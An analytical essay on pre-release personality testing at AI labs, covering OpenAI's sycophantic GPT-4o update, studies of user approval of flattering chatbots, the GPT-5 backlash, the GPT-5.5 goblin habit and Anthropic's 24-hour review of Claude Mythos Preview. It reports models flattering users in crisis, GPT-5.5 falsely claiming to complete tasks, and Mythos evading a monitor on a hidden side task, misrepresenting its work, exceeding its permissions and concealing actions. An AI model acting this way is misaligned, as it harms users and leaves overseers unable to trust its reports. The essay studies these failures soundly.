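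Their record is less impressive if the previous model was sycophantic too, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe it. OpenAI returned users to that model, a version from late March that staff called GG, and said its responses were more balanced. GG is probably the update OpenAI had announced on 27 March as "more intuitive, creative, and collaborative". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to go back further because it would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

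Altman's comments support them. He wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying", according to Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025). Those would include both the March version and HH. In March, Altman and other leaders had also begun to receive strange emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them in a way no person ever had.

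Neither account mentions testers objecting to GG at its own vibe check. Either they raised an objection that nobody has reported, or they missed a milder case of the fault they noticed in HH a month later. If they missed it, one possible reason is that they compared each version with the one before it, so small increases in flattery could pass until one was large enough to notice.

If a binding vibe check had let the testers stop HH that April, users would have been spared a few days of extreme flattery, but they would still have been talking to GG. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who went to hospital and three who died. They describe the chatbot harming some users throughout the spring and summer, but HH was available for less than a week of that time.

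GPT-4o remained in ChatGPT, with interruptions, until February 2026. OpenAI says GPT-4o's successor, GPT-5, reduced sycophancy by more than two-thirds, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*.

### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI made its first promises on 29 April in a post titled *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would instead give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. It also promised to let more users test models before release, expand its evaluations and offer a choice of personalities. Willison called the post "relatively thin", and it did not mention the vibe check.

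The account of 2 May went much further. In it, OpenAI promised to:

- approve model behaviour explicitly for each launch, and formally consider hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as "blocking concerns";
- add, in some cases, an "alpha" phase in which volunteers would try a model and give direct feedback before launch;
- give spot checks and interactive testing more weight in the final decision;
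- improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and add sycophancy evaluations to the release process;
- test more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec;
- announce even subtle updates, and explain the known limitations of each.

With the first of these, OpenAI made the commitment most relevant to informal testing. It said that indirect measurements or "qualitative signals" could now lead it to block a launch, even if the A/B test had gone well, as it had in April. On paper, the vibe check could now contribute to a decision to block a release.

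The wording still left OpenAI considerable freedom. The company did not say who would judge the qualitative signals, how many testers would have to object or how serious their objections would have to be. It also spoke of "weighing" qualitative signals against quantitative ones, so it could still release a model despite an objection. It did not promise to stop using thumbs-up clicks as a reward signal and still described them as often useful.

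Staff may have drawn a narrower lesson. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, people inside the company mainly concluded that it urgently needed tests for sycophancy. Such tests would help detect another sycophantic model, but would not help testers who noticed a different fault that nobody yet knew how to measure.

Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, welcomed the second account and compared it to a good report on a service outage. He thought the "biggest miss" was OpenAI's decision to follow the automated evaluations and A/B tests over the vibe checks. He considered the new precautions sensible, and was surprised that OpenAI had apparently never used the thumbs-up data in this way, even though it had collected the data for a couple of years.

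Other critics thought OpenAI's promise was too weak. It allows an unexplained objection from testers to stop a launch, but management decides whether the objection is strong enough. These critics wanted the testers to have a veto. If the testers collectively found that a model felt wrong, the company would not be able to release it until it had found out why or persuaded them to accept it.

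## What user approval measures: flattery experiments and the GPT-5 launch

OpenAI overruled its testers partly because HH had won its A/B test. That was a good reason only if people tend to prefer the model whose personality is better for them. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups tested whether they do by comparing people's reactions to more and less flattering chatbots. OpenAI unintentionally ran a far larger experiment in August 2025, when it replaced GPT-4o with a less flattering model and many users demanded the old one back.

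### How people rate a chatbot that takes their side

The best-known experiments are in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), by Cheng, Lee and colleagues. The researchers first measured how often 11 leading models endorse what a user has done. Some of the test cases came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. On 2,000 posts where the forum had decided the writer was in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average.

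In the most realistic experiment, 800 people each talked to a chatbot for eight turns about a past conflict from their own lives. One version endorsed people's actions about as often as commercial models do, and the other disapproved of those actions. People who talked to the endorsing version rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or take other steps to repair the relationship.

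They still rated the endorsing version's answers 0.46 points higher for quality and trusted it more by a similar margin, and their willingness to use it again was 0.61 points higher. These gaps are modest for any one person but large enough to decide an A/B test.

The researchers had no independent verdict on the conflicts in the live chats, so some people may have deserved the support they received. Two further experiments, with 1,605 people in total, removed that doubt by using conflicts in which readers of the Reddit forum had judged the writer to be wrong. Participants imagined being the writer and read one reply, which either endorsed the writer's actions or agreed with the readers' judgment.

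Participants rated the endorsing reply higher for quality, by 0.64 points in one experiment and 0.90 in the other, although it was misleading by the forum's standard. It also made them feel more "in the right", by 2.07 and 1.55 points. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had read the critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read the endorsing one.

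*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found a similar preference in politics, across three experiments with 3,285 people. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the designs. In the first experiment, 1,083 people had a short discussion with GPT-4o. Some discussed gun control with a version that validated their views, one that challenged them, or one that had no special instructions. A control group talked about cats and dogs.

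The third experiment, with 1,183 people, tested the effects of validation and one-sided facts separately. Validation explained most of people's enjoyment of the conversation, while one-sided facts explained most of the change in how extreme and certain their opinions became. A developer who measures only enjoyment would therefore learn little about how a conversation affected a user's beliefs.

### Liking for flattery or dislike of criticism

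Both groups of researchers compared a flattering chatbot with one that disagreed, so part of the gap in ratings may exist because participants disliked criticism. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison, and say participants often took "neutral" replies as mild support.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) gave 500 people short, unlabelled conversations with flattering, neutral and challenging versions of a chatbot, then asked which they would most like to continue with. They made the neutral version by having a second model remove any validating language from the first model's answers. The flattering version received 54.6% of the votes, compared with about a third if people had chosen at random.

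Most people who chose the flattering version said it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. In a separate experiment with 391 people, the flattering version scored higher than the neutral one for making people feel validated (*d* = 0.73, where *d* is the difference in standard deviations) and cared for (*d* = 0.54). The two versions did not detectably differ on practical advice and new perspectives (*d* = 0.07). People could evidently distinguish comfort from advice when the researchers asked about each.

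Flattery therefore attracts people even when the alternative is not critical. The harm to their judgement looks less certain when flattery is compared with a neutral chatbot. In another experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that one flattering conversation about a conflict did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. They used different measures from Cheng and colleagues, so the results don't contradict each other. But the disapproving chatbot in the earlier experiments may have caused part of the difference by making people more apologetic.

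There is also evidence that more flattery does not increase approval. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people discuss policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One version had no special instructions. The "objective" version put accuracy ahead of agreement while remaining respectful, and the other two flattered the user, one mildly and one strongly.

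People rated the objective version lowest. On five-point scales, it averaged 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, while the version without instructions averaged 4.41 and 4.26. But neither flattering version scored significantly better than the one without instructions.

In a separate test, the researchers asked each version factual questions and then repeatedly argued for a wrong answer. The objective version ended with 81.9% of its answers correct, the version without instructions with 59.6%, and the strongly flattering version with 8.7%. A developer relying on user ratings would have missed the drop from 59.6% to 8.7% and marked down the most accurate version.

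Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and approval in different conversations, so they did not show that anyone knowingly preferred a wrong answer. People may have disliked the objective version's manner as well as its disagreement with them. It also had no clear practical benefit in a second study, in which 198 people used the four versions for feedback on emails they had written. The quality of the final emails did not differ detectably between versions.

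HH's win in its A/B test seems to conflict with this finding, since HH flattered people more than a model that was already flattering. HH also differed from its rivals in other ways, which may be why it won. The size of the trials could also explain the conflict. Suppose 51% of users prefer the more flattering of two answers. In 200 comparisons, the result typically varies by about 3.5 percentage points through chance, enough to hide so small a preference. In 100,000 comparisons, it varies by about 0.16 points, so the flattering answer clearly wins. Naveed and Fain had only about 50 people per version, too few to detect a preference that a company with hundreds of millions of users could easily measure.

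Ordinary models may also flatter so much already that more flattery makes little difference. On one benchmark where a neutral model would score about 50%, the version of GPT-5.4-mini without instructions agreed with users' stated opinions 71.7% of the time. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports a similar result from an experiment in which 557 people tried to work out a hidden rule about number sequences with an AI's help. An unmodified model hindered them and inflated their confidence about as much as one instructed to be sycophantic.

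### Whether people notice

Many participants did not recognise the flattery. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest". Those in Rathje and colleagues' experiments saw the flattering chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased.

Flattery is harder to notice when the language is restrained. Schneier on Security's *AI Chatbots and Trust* (2026) gives an example from the work of Cheng and colleagues, in which a user had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed. The model replied that his actions, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine desire to understand the relationship. The reply contains no effusive praise, and a user could easily take it for a considered judgement.

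People detect flattery much better when asked about it directly. In an experiment reported in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated chatbots on questions written to detect sycophancy, and they scored the highly sycophantic ones much higher for it (*d* = 2.32). These chatbots differed a great deal, so people might not notice a small change between two versions of one model. Still, the result suggests that companies could improve A/B tests inexpensively by asking some participants whether the model agreed with them too readily, as well as whether they liked its answers.

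Some researchers have found that obvious flattery lowers approval. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2025), 224 people discussed self-driving cars with a version of GPT-4o. The chatbot either praised them or kept a neutral tone, and either adopted their opinion or kept presenting both sides. Adopting their opinion made the chatbot seem less authentic when it also praised them (3.55 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.03 when it presented both sides), but more authentic when its tone was neutral (4.09 compared with 3.71).

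If that pattern holds generally, a developer who removes a model's gushing praise but leaves its tendency to agree with users will make people trust it more, even though that tendency is a reason to trust it less. But the effect was small, and participants barely noticed the difference in tone. They rated the praising version 4.97 for being complimentary and the neutral version 4.81.

Flattery also seems less successful on tasks with a right answer. In *Flattering to Deceive* (2024), a study of 100 people, those whose chatbot gave false answers to match their beliefs relied on it only 58% of the time, and trusted it less by the end. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025), novices given a technical problem felt they had improved more with the less sycophantic of two chatbots. But they rated the two about equally helpful and reliable, and largely failed to notice the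 sycophancy. One participant held a mistaken theory about the problem, ignored the chatbot's correction, and then rated it low on reliability because it had disagreed.

The experiments suggest that approval is better evidence about a model's work than about its personality. Users have a reason to mark a chatbot down if their program still crashes, but they have no such immediate test when they are reassured by a chatbot that they were right to stop speaking to their sister.

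### The GPT-5 launch

OpenAI released GPT-5 on Thursday 7 August 2025 and made it ChatGPT's default model. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, it was less validating than GPT-4o and pushed back against delusional thinking. The comparison by Vasan's team at Stanford was one of two outside assessments in its favour. The other came from a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that had previously worked with OpenAI. The laboratory found GPT-5 significantly better in simulated mental health crises, but still weak in responding to people who felt addicted to chatbots.

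Many users were furious. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes a Reddit forum that filled with complaints almost immediately because OpenAI had removed the older models without warning. In a post that received 10,000 upvotes, one user said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety, depression and "some of the darkest periods of my life". Others told The New York Times or wrote online that GPT-5 was colder and that they felt they had lost a friend.

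Users complained about more than personality. Some had lost a model their work depended on, and others suspected that ChatGPT was now sending their questions to cheaper models.

By Sunday 10 August, Altman had promised to bring GPT-4o back. He also said ChatGPT would show which model was answering, and raised the limit on GPT-5's slower reasoning mode to 3,000 uses a week for paying customers. He wrote that people's attachment to particular models felt "different and stronger" than their attachment to earlier technologies, and that removing the old models suddenly had been a mistake.

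That October, OpenAI updated GPT-5 to recognise users in distress more reliably and calm such conversations. In the middle of the month, Altman announced that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", so ChatGPT could again behave more like a friend. Users could choose a personality such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly", and OpenAI planned to allow erotic conversations for adults.

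Letting users choose a chatbot's personality gives them more control, but it probably won't reduce flattery much. When Ibrahim and colleagues let people try three styles and pick one, most picked the flattering one. They conclude that developers will have to deal with sycophancy mainly in the model itself.

Ibrahim and colleagues continued to use GPT-4o after OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in February 2026. They built their chatbots on a version from November 2024, and their experiments ran until April 2026.

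### The "Code Orange" memo

In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in an urgent announcement to all OpenAI employees. Four employees with access to the company's Slack described it to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Turley wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The announcement linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users 5% by the end of the year.

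The target gave staff a reason to favour whatever brought people back each day, less than six months after OpenAI had promised to rely less on short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries don't report any instruction to make the model more flattering, and a company can attract users in other ways, such as making its product faster. But a tester who objected to an overly warm model that autumn would have been objecting to something that might help the company meet its target.

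OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, defended the attention to return visits by calling them a sign that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". They often are, since people abandon useless products. But OpenAI and MIT researchers surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month, and on average, the people who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already lonely or unwell may have turned to the chatbot more. Either way, a rise in daily use is poor evidence that users are doing well.

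### Two protests with opposite effects

User complaints led OpenAI to withdraw an excessively flattering model in April 2025. That August, after GPT-5 launched, complaints led the company to restore an older model that was more flattering than GPT-5. A policy of always giving in to protest would have removed a fault in April but partly undone a safety improvement in August.

Usage figures would have been a worse guide. People came back more often when they used HH, and Turley said the safer GPT-5 failed to connect with users. A company that followed usage alone would have kept HH and made GPT-5 more like its predecessor.

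The two groups of protesters may have contained different people. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of users' online posts, found some people who wrote that ChatGPT's constant validation made its feedback worthless and others who valued the validation as a form of therapy. Whichever way a company changes the model, one of these groups will have reason to complain, and the volume of complaints mainly reflects which group is larger or angrier.

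The content of users' complaints is more informative than their number. In April, users posted conversations, including one in which the chatbot praised a person who had stopped taking medication, and any reader could see that the answer was wrong. One such conversation would have been worth investigating even if nobody else had complained. Some of the August complaints, such as those about broken workflows, were equally easy to check. But a user's statement that GPT-5 felt cold is weak evidence of whether its answers were worse.

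"Cold" is also ambiguous. It can mean that a model's tone is unfriendly, which a developer could correct without making the model agree more, or that the model no longer takes the user's side. Cheng and colleagues tested tone and agreement separately in one of their experiments on hypothetical conflicts. A friendly, human-like tone made no significant difference to people's ratings of a reply's quality or their willingness to return, while endorsing their actions raised both. Some users who asked for GPT-4o's warmth may therefore have been missing its agreement. However, participants in that experiment read only one reply, and tone may matter more to someone who talks to the same chatbot every day.

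Warmth and agreement may also be hard to separate in practice. Ibrahim and colleagues cite earlier work by members of their team that found training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. A company that responds to complaints about coldness by training for warmth would then need to measure sycophancy again.

### Whether losing a familiar model is a harm

One reply is that the August protesters had a valid complaint even if they were wrong about GPT-4o's quality, because losing the model was itself harmful. Altman partly accepted this when he called the sudden removal a mistake. Platformer argues that developers should give people at least several months' notice before shutting off a model, unless the model poses a risk of catastrophic harm.

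OpenAI had seen such attachments before. In 2020 and 2021, its technology powered some of the chatbot companions in the app Replika. When Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote that they needed their companions to manage depression, anxiety and suicidal thoughts. In 2024, OpenAI gave red teamers early access to a more human-like voice mode, and some told the chatbot "I'll miss you" when the testing ended.

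Many people are also at risk. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.15% of users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, which would be about 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users.

Their distress is real, but it is less clear that GPT-4o gave them the lasting help they credited it with. Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 people to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot, for three weeks. People using the flattering chatbot felt increasingly understood by it, and they felt better after each conversation than people using the neutral one.

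But the researchers found no difference in emotional well-being between users of the three chatbots over the study. People in the flattering group were slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than people in the neutral group (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). So a user could accurately report that GPT-4o had comforted them every evening and still be wrong about its effect on their life.

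The participants in these experiments were ordinary adults whom researchers had assigned to a chatbot, and probably few depended on it as heavily as the Reddit poster depended on GPT-4o. Someone that dependent might have benefited or suffered more from the model than a three-week study of typical users would show. None of the experiments followed dependent users before and after a model was removed, which researchers would need to do to measure the harm of losing it.

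Even if withdrawing a model does great harm, that is mainly a reason to withdraw it gradually. A company could announce the date well in advance and close the old model to new users, giving those who rely on it time to adjust. Keeping it available to everyone would let more people become attached and expose them to the flattery that made the company want to replace it.

Attachment also makes a late correction harder than an early one. Probably few people had come to depend on HH before OpenAI withdrew it. By the time OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, it had been available for more than a year and people had built it into their lives. Testers who talk only to the new model can't discover how much users will miss the old one. To find out before a launch, a company would have to ask the people who use the old model most.

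## The goblin habit in GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5

After users complained that GPT-5 was cold, OpenAI added four personalities to ChatGPT, including one called "Nerdy", according to Mint's *Explained*. Training models to be nerdy had the unintended effect of making them mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures more and more often over the next few versions.

The habit was mostly harmless, but OpenAI traced it from the first complaints to a probable cause in training, and published more figures about it than about the flattery of April 2025. Most of what outsiders know comes from OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, published on 29 April 2026.

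### From a complaint to a count

In November 2025, soon after GPT-5.1 launched, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to look into its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked colleagues to include those words in the check. They found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%.

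No evaluation had detected the problem. OpenAI contrasts the habit with ordinary bugs, which show up as a falling test score or a sudden jump in a training metric. A single "little goblin" could be charming, so a person or program grading one answer at a time had no reason to mark it down. The fault was the repetition, which someone could notice only by reading many answers, or by first suspecting the word and then counting it across them.

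The researcher's suspicion also needed checking, because people who notice an odd word tend to keep noticing it, and a few sightings could have been a coincidence. The count showed that the increase was real.

A 175% rise in the use of "goblin" doesn't show whether the increase mattered, because OpenAI hasn't published how common the word was before GPT-5.1. It could have gone from 4 answers in 100,000 to 11, which hardly anyone would notice, or from 4 in 100 to 11, which is about one answer in nine.

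OpenAI says the numbers did not look especially alarming at the time. Futurism's *OpenAI Strangely Concerned About Goblins* is harsher, saying the researchers chose to ignore the finding.

The users' original complaint, that the model was overfamiliar, also got less attention than the goblins. In its account, OpenAI gives figures for two words but none for overfamiliarity, and it doesn't say whether it corrected the problem. Overfamiliarity is much harder to count, because a model can be too familiar without using any particular word.

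### The link to the Nerdy personality

OpenAI and its users noticed a larger increase with GPT-5.4, released in March 2026. Some users said that "goblin" was turning up in "almost every conversation", according to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) quotes one of the phrases users reported, "because ovens are filthy little goblins".

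In a second analysis, OpenAI compared users who had chosen different personalities. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as common per response under Nerdy as elsewhere.

The system prompt for Nerdy, which told the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language", explained part of the habit. But the habit had grown with each release, so the researchers suspected that something in the training was amplifying it.

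OpenAI argues that a general internet fashion for goblins would have spread more evenly across ChatGPT. In *How an RL glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture*, the blogger andreea finds this reasonable but insufficient, because internet culture could still have supplied the vocabulary. The two explanations are compatible, since OpenAI's evidence concerns why the models came to use the word more often, and its account doesn't explain why training settled on goblins rather than, say, dragons.

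### How training could have spread the habit

To find the source, the researchers used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to examine answers that the models had written during reinforcement learning. For each task, they checked whether each reward signal gave higher scores to answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" than to answers without those words. A signal that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, scoring answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined.

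A signal unaffected by the words would favour them in roughly half the datasets by chance. The figure shows how consistently the signal favoured them, but not how strongly.

A weak preference can have a large effect because reinforcement learning applies it repeatedly. Suppose "goblin" appears in one answer in 10,000, and each round of training raises the odds of its appearing by 10%. After 40 rounds, the odds will have grown about 45-fold and the word will appear in roughly one answer in 220, though the increase in any single round would have been too small to look like a mistake.

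OpenAI applied this reward only when the model was using the Nerdy prompt. But every personality uses the same underlying model, so what the model learns under one prompt can affect its answers under another. The researchers tracked the two words through training, with and without the Nerdy prompt, and found that mentions grew by nearly the same proportion in both cases.

The habit could grow by the same "relative proportion" everywhere and still be concentrated in Nerdy. For example, mentions might have quadrupled from 1 in 100 answers to 4 in 100 under Nerdy, and from 1 in 10,000 to 4 in 10,000 elsewhere. Nerdy users would then see goblins often, while most other users would never see one.

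OpenAI's reuse of the models' own answers probably strengthened the habit. Developers often take answers that a model wrote during reinforcement learning and use them as examples in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns by imitating good answers. If some of these examples mention goblins, the next model learns to mention goblins as part of a good answer. It then mentions them more often, and some of those answers may become examples in the next round.

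When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also found that "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" had become tics, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

This explanation is better supported than the one for HH, the flattering version of GPT-4o, because OpenAI directly measured which outputs the reward scored higher. It is still unproven. OpenAI says only that the evidence "suggests" the habit spread from Nerdy, and it hasn't reported training a comparable model without the Nerdy reward to see whether the habit disappeared.

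*Who Put Goblins into GPT-5.5?* (2026), a post on a personal blog, reports that mentions of "goblin" rose by 3,881.4% under the Nerdy personality between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 but fell by 3.2% under the default one. The text of OpenAI's account doesn't contain these figures. If they are right, they complicate the story, because the habit barely grew in ordinary conversations over those versions, whatever was happening during training.

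GPT-5.5 gives clearer evidence that the habit had spread. It used the creature words more than GPT-5.4 had, and the Nerdy system prompt could not have caused the increase because OpenAI never offered that personality with GPT-5.5.

### Why an outsider's test found nothing

In late April 2026, before OpenAI had explained the habit, people outside the company tried to reproduce it. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* describes about an hour of experiments with five models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. Each model was asked ten times for a creature beginning with "G", and GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time. GPT-5.5 also never mentioned a goblin when asked ten times what it would want to discuss about fantasy and adventure.

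The author concluded that the results counted against the theory that the habit came from training on human ratings, since such a habit ought to show up in answers to simple questions. A day later, OpenAI traced the habit to a reward signal, and the author conceded that a rival guess by the blogger Scott Alexander had been right. Alexander had suggested that a few raters liked goblin imagery and that training had exaggerated their approval.

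The sample was small. Ten answers without a goblin are consistent, at 95% confidence, with goblins appearing in up to a quarter of all answers. More importantly, the questions were the wrong kind. The models had learned to use goblins as metaphors for things such as a bug in a program or a dirty oven, and a question about creatures does not call for such a metaphor. One commenter, who had asked ChatGPT for a wry sense of humour and told it that the goblins were welcome, saw goblins and tiny hats in every other reply.

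OpenAI's staff had an advantage in noticing the habit, mostly because they were using GPT-5.5 for programming rather than because of their expertise. Programming gave the model plenty of bugs to compare to goblins.

The habit did appear in a much larger sample from Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two anonymous models. Arena plotted the use of "goblin", "gremlin" and similar words in successive GPT models and confirmed an increase with GPT-5.5. Its staff said they had not instructed the model to avoid the words, according to Mint's *Why did OpenAI ban its Codex AI from talking about ‘goblins’*.

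Arena's data also makes it unlikely that OpenAI invented the problem for publicity, as some people suspected when Altman joked that GPT-6 would have "extra goblins". Gizmodo reported that Nik Pash, who works on Codex, denied it was a marketing gimmick.

### The release of GPT-5.5

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March. It also filtered creature words out of its training data and removed the reward signal that favoured goblins. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before the researchers found the cause.

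OpenAI says its employees "immediately noticed" the habit when they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked the model to draw a unicorn out of text characters and got something that looked more like a goblin, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. (One odd drawing is weak evidence, since models often draw badly.)

OpenAI dealt with the problem by instructing the model in Codex never to talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless this was "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's request. Gizmodo notes that the instruction appeared twice in the prompt. According to *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), OpenAI released the model on 23 April and made it available the next day through its API, which lets other companies build the model into their own products.

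Like the new system prompt that OpenAI gave GPT-4o in April 2025, the instruction suppressed a habit without removing it from the model. It also covered only one product. Arena's users used GPT-5.5 without it, as did developers on the API unless they added a similar instruction themselves. Mint reports that people who used the model with OpenClaw, a platform that lets an AI agent operate a computer, found their agents talking about goblins more and more.

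### Whether the habit should have delayed the release

OpenAI had a good case for going ahead. Users can see at once that a goblin is out of place, whereas they often don't recognise flattery. A silly metaphor also doesn't make a correct answer wrong, and a gate strict enough to stop a model for this would probably stop almost every model. Some people liked the goblins. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* ends with a plea to "keep AI weird", and OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the ban.

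OpenAI also released GPT-5.5 with a more serious fault that a formal test had measured. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave the model an impossible programming task. GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed it in 29% of attempts, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4, according to OpenAI's system card. Apollo found no deceptive actions in its other tests of this kind, and no evidence that the model was substantially more dangerous overall. Still, the informality of the evidence is unlikely to be the only reason OpenAI released the model with the goblin habit, because the company also accepted a worse result from a formal test.

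In May 2025, OpenAI promised to treat personality as a possible reason to block a launch. The release of GPT-5.5 is weak evidence of whether it kept that promise, because a company would probably have released a model with this fault whether or not it took the promise seriously. OpenAI's account doesn't mention anyone asking for a delay, so there may have been no objection to overrule.

Outsiders also can't tell whether anyone formally considered the matter. The system card has sections on jailbreaks, hallucinations, bias and many other subjects, but none on personality, tone or sycophancy. OpenAI may have tested for these without publishing the results. In 2025 it had promised to explain the known limitations of its updates, and its staff knew about the goblins before the launch. It published its full explanation six days after the launch, and one day after Wired reported the strange instruction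 in Codex.

The earlier decision, in November, is harder to defend because OpenAI knew only that an unexplained habit was growing. Whatever was causing it could also have been spreading something worse than a figure of speech. By April, OpenAI knew roughly where the habit came from and had good reason to think it harmless. Mother Jones makes the related criticism that OpenAI is pushing for less regulation while admitting that it is still learning how its models work.

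OpenAI could have looked further without withdrawing GPT-5.1. Its second investigation began by comparing the personalities, which it could have done in November. If it had found the faulty reward then, it might have kept the goblins out of the training data for GPT-5.5.

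## The 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview

In February 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, barred its staff from using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview as an agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) until a team had tested it for 24 hours. Unlike OpenAI's vibe check, this short check had the power to hold a model back. The team cleared the model, but over the following weeks staff saw worse behaviour in ordinary use than the team had found.

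Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, published on 7 April, describes and criticises the review. The gate covered only internal use. The company later decided not to offer the model to the general public, but largely because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting security flaws. It gave access to selected partners who maintain important software.

### How the review worked

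Anthropic had previously let staff use a new model version as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. Early versions could therefore work with considerable autonomy in Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Mythos Preview improved so much during training that Anthropic wanted more assurance before giving it access to the company's systems.

Specialists in alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend), interpretability (what happens inside a model as it works) and security ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. A small group of testers had access to the model in the meantime. The assessments included:

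- an automated behavioural audit, and a second version of it that made the model less likely to suspect a test;
- tests of whether the model could evade safeguards, and whether it deliberately did badly on tests of dangerous abilities;
- a measurement of how much reasoning it could do without writing any of it down;
- a replay of a week of real requests from staff to coding agents;
- a review of its recent behaviour in reinforcement learning;
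- informal probing by security specialists, to see whether the model would steal its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or the company's most important cryptographic keys.

Only the last of these resembled a vibe check, though the specialists were looking for particular acts. The team combined its findings into a single recommendation, which research leaders reviewed before lifting the block.

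The block stayed in place until someone decided to remove it. In April 2025, by contrast, OpenAI had to weigh its testers' doubts against good results for an update that was nearly ready to launch. Caution was also easier for Anthropic. Delaying internal use by a day is much less disruptive than postponing a launch, and if the team wrongly approved the model, the company's own systems would be the first at risk.

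In its description of the review, Anthropic doesn't say how bad the findings would have had to be for the leaders to keep the block.

### What the team found and what emerged later

The team found no evidence that the model had coherent misaligned goals, meaning consistent aims of its own that conflict with what its developers want. Even under pressure, the model refused to help steal its weights or the keys. In one test, it received malicious instructions and told the user about them instead of following them.

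Less reassuringly, the model was better than its predecessor at completing a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. It could also do more reasoning without showing it in its written thoughts, where people might check it. It sometimes misrepresented its work by inventing steps or inputs, or by submitting mathematical proofs it knew were wrong. The team recommended going ahead, and staff began using the model on 24 February.

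Anthropic later observed a few dozen significant incidents in which the model took reckless steps to complete a task, sometimes exceeding its permissions. In rare cases, it also seemed to conceal what it had done. Nearly all the incidents involved early versions, and the company adjusted the training several times in response. Anthropic considers the final version greatly improved but says the tendency is not completely gone.

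Anthropic admits that it did not know how much risk these versions posed when it first let staff use them. It judges that the risk was manageable in the end, but says such a surprise "sets a concerning precedent".

The team may still have answered its main question correctly. After investigating the incidents, Anthropic was fairly confident that the model had been trying to complete its assigned task by unacceptable means, rather than pursuing a hidden goal. The review had concentrated on the possibility that the model would turn against the company, but the larger problem turned out to be that it was too zealous in doing what staff asked.

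The formal tests were also misleading about the overall danger. Whenever Anthropic tested the model's inclinations separately from its abilities, every version the company had used looked safer than Claude Opus 4.6, the previous leading model. Anthropic compares Mythos Preview to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but may put clients in greater danger by leading them on harder climbs.

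Suppose an older model does something reckless in two tasks out of 1,000 and causes an average of one hour's damage each time. A newer model does so in one task out of 1,000, but staff trust it with more systems and the damage averages ten hours. A test that counts only reckless acts would show an improvement, because the newer model is reckless half as often, even though it does five times as much damage overall.

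### Why a day was not enough

In a later retrospective, Anthropic concluded that the review had not tested long agent sessions hard enough, although these worried the company most. It blamed the difficulty of simulating such sessions, the small number of people with access and the short review window.

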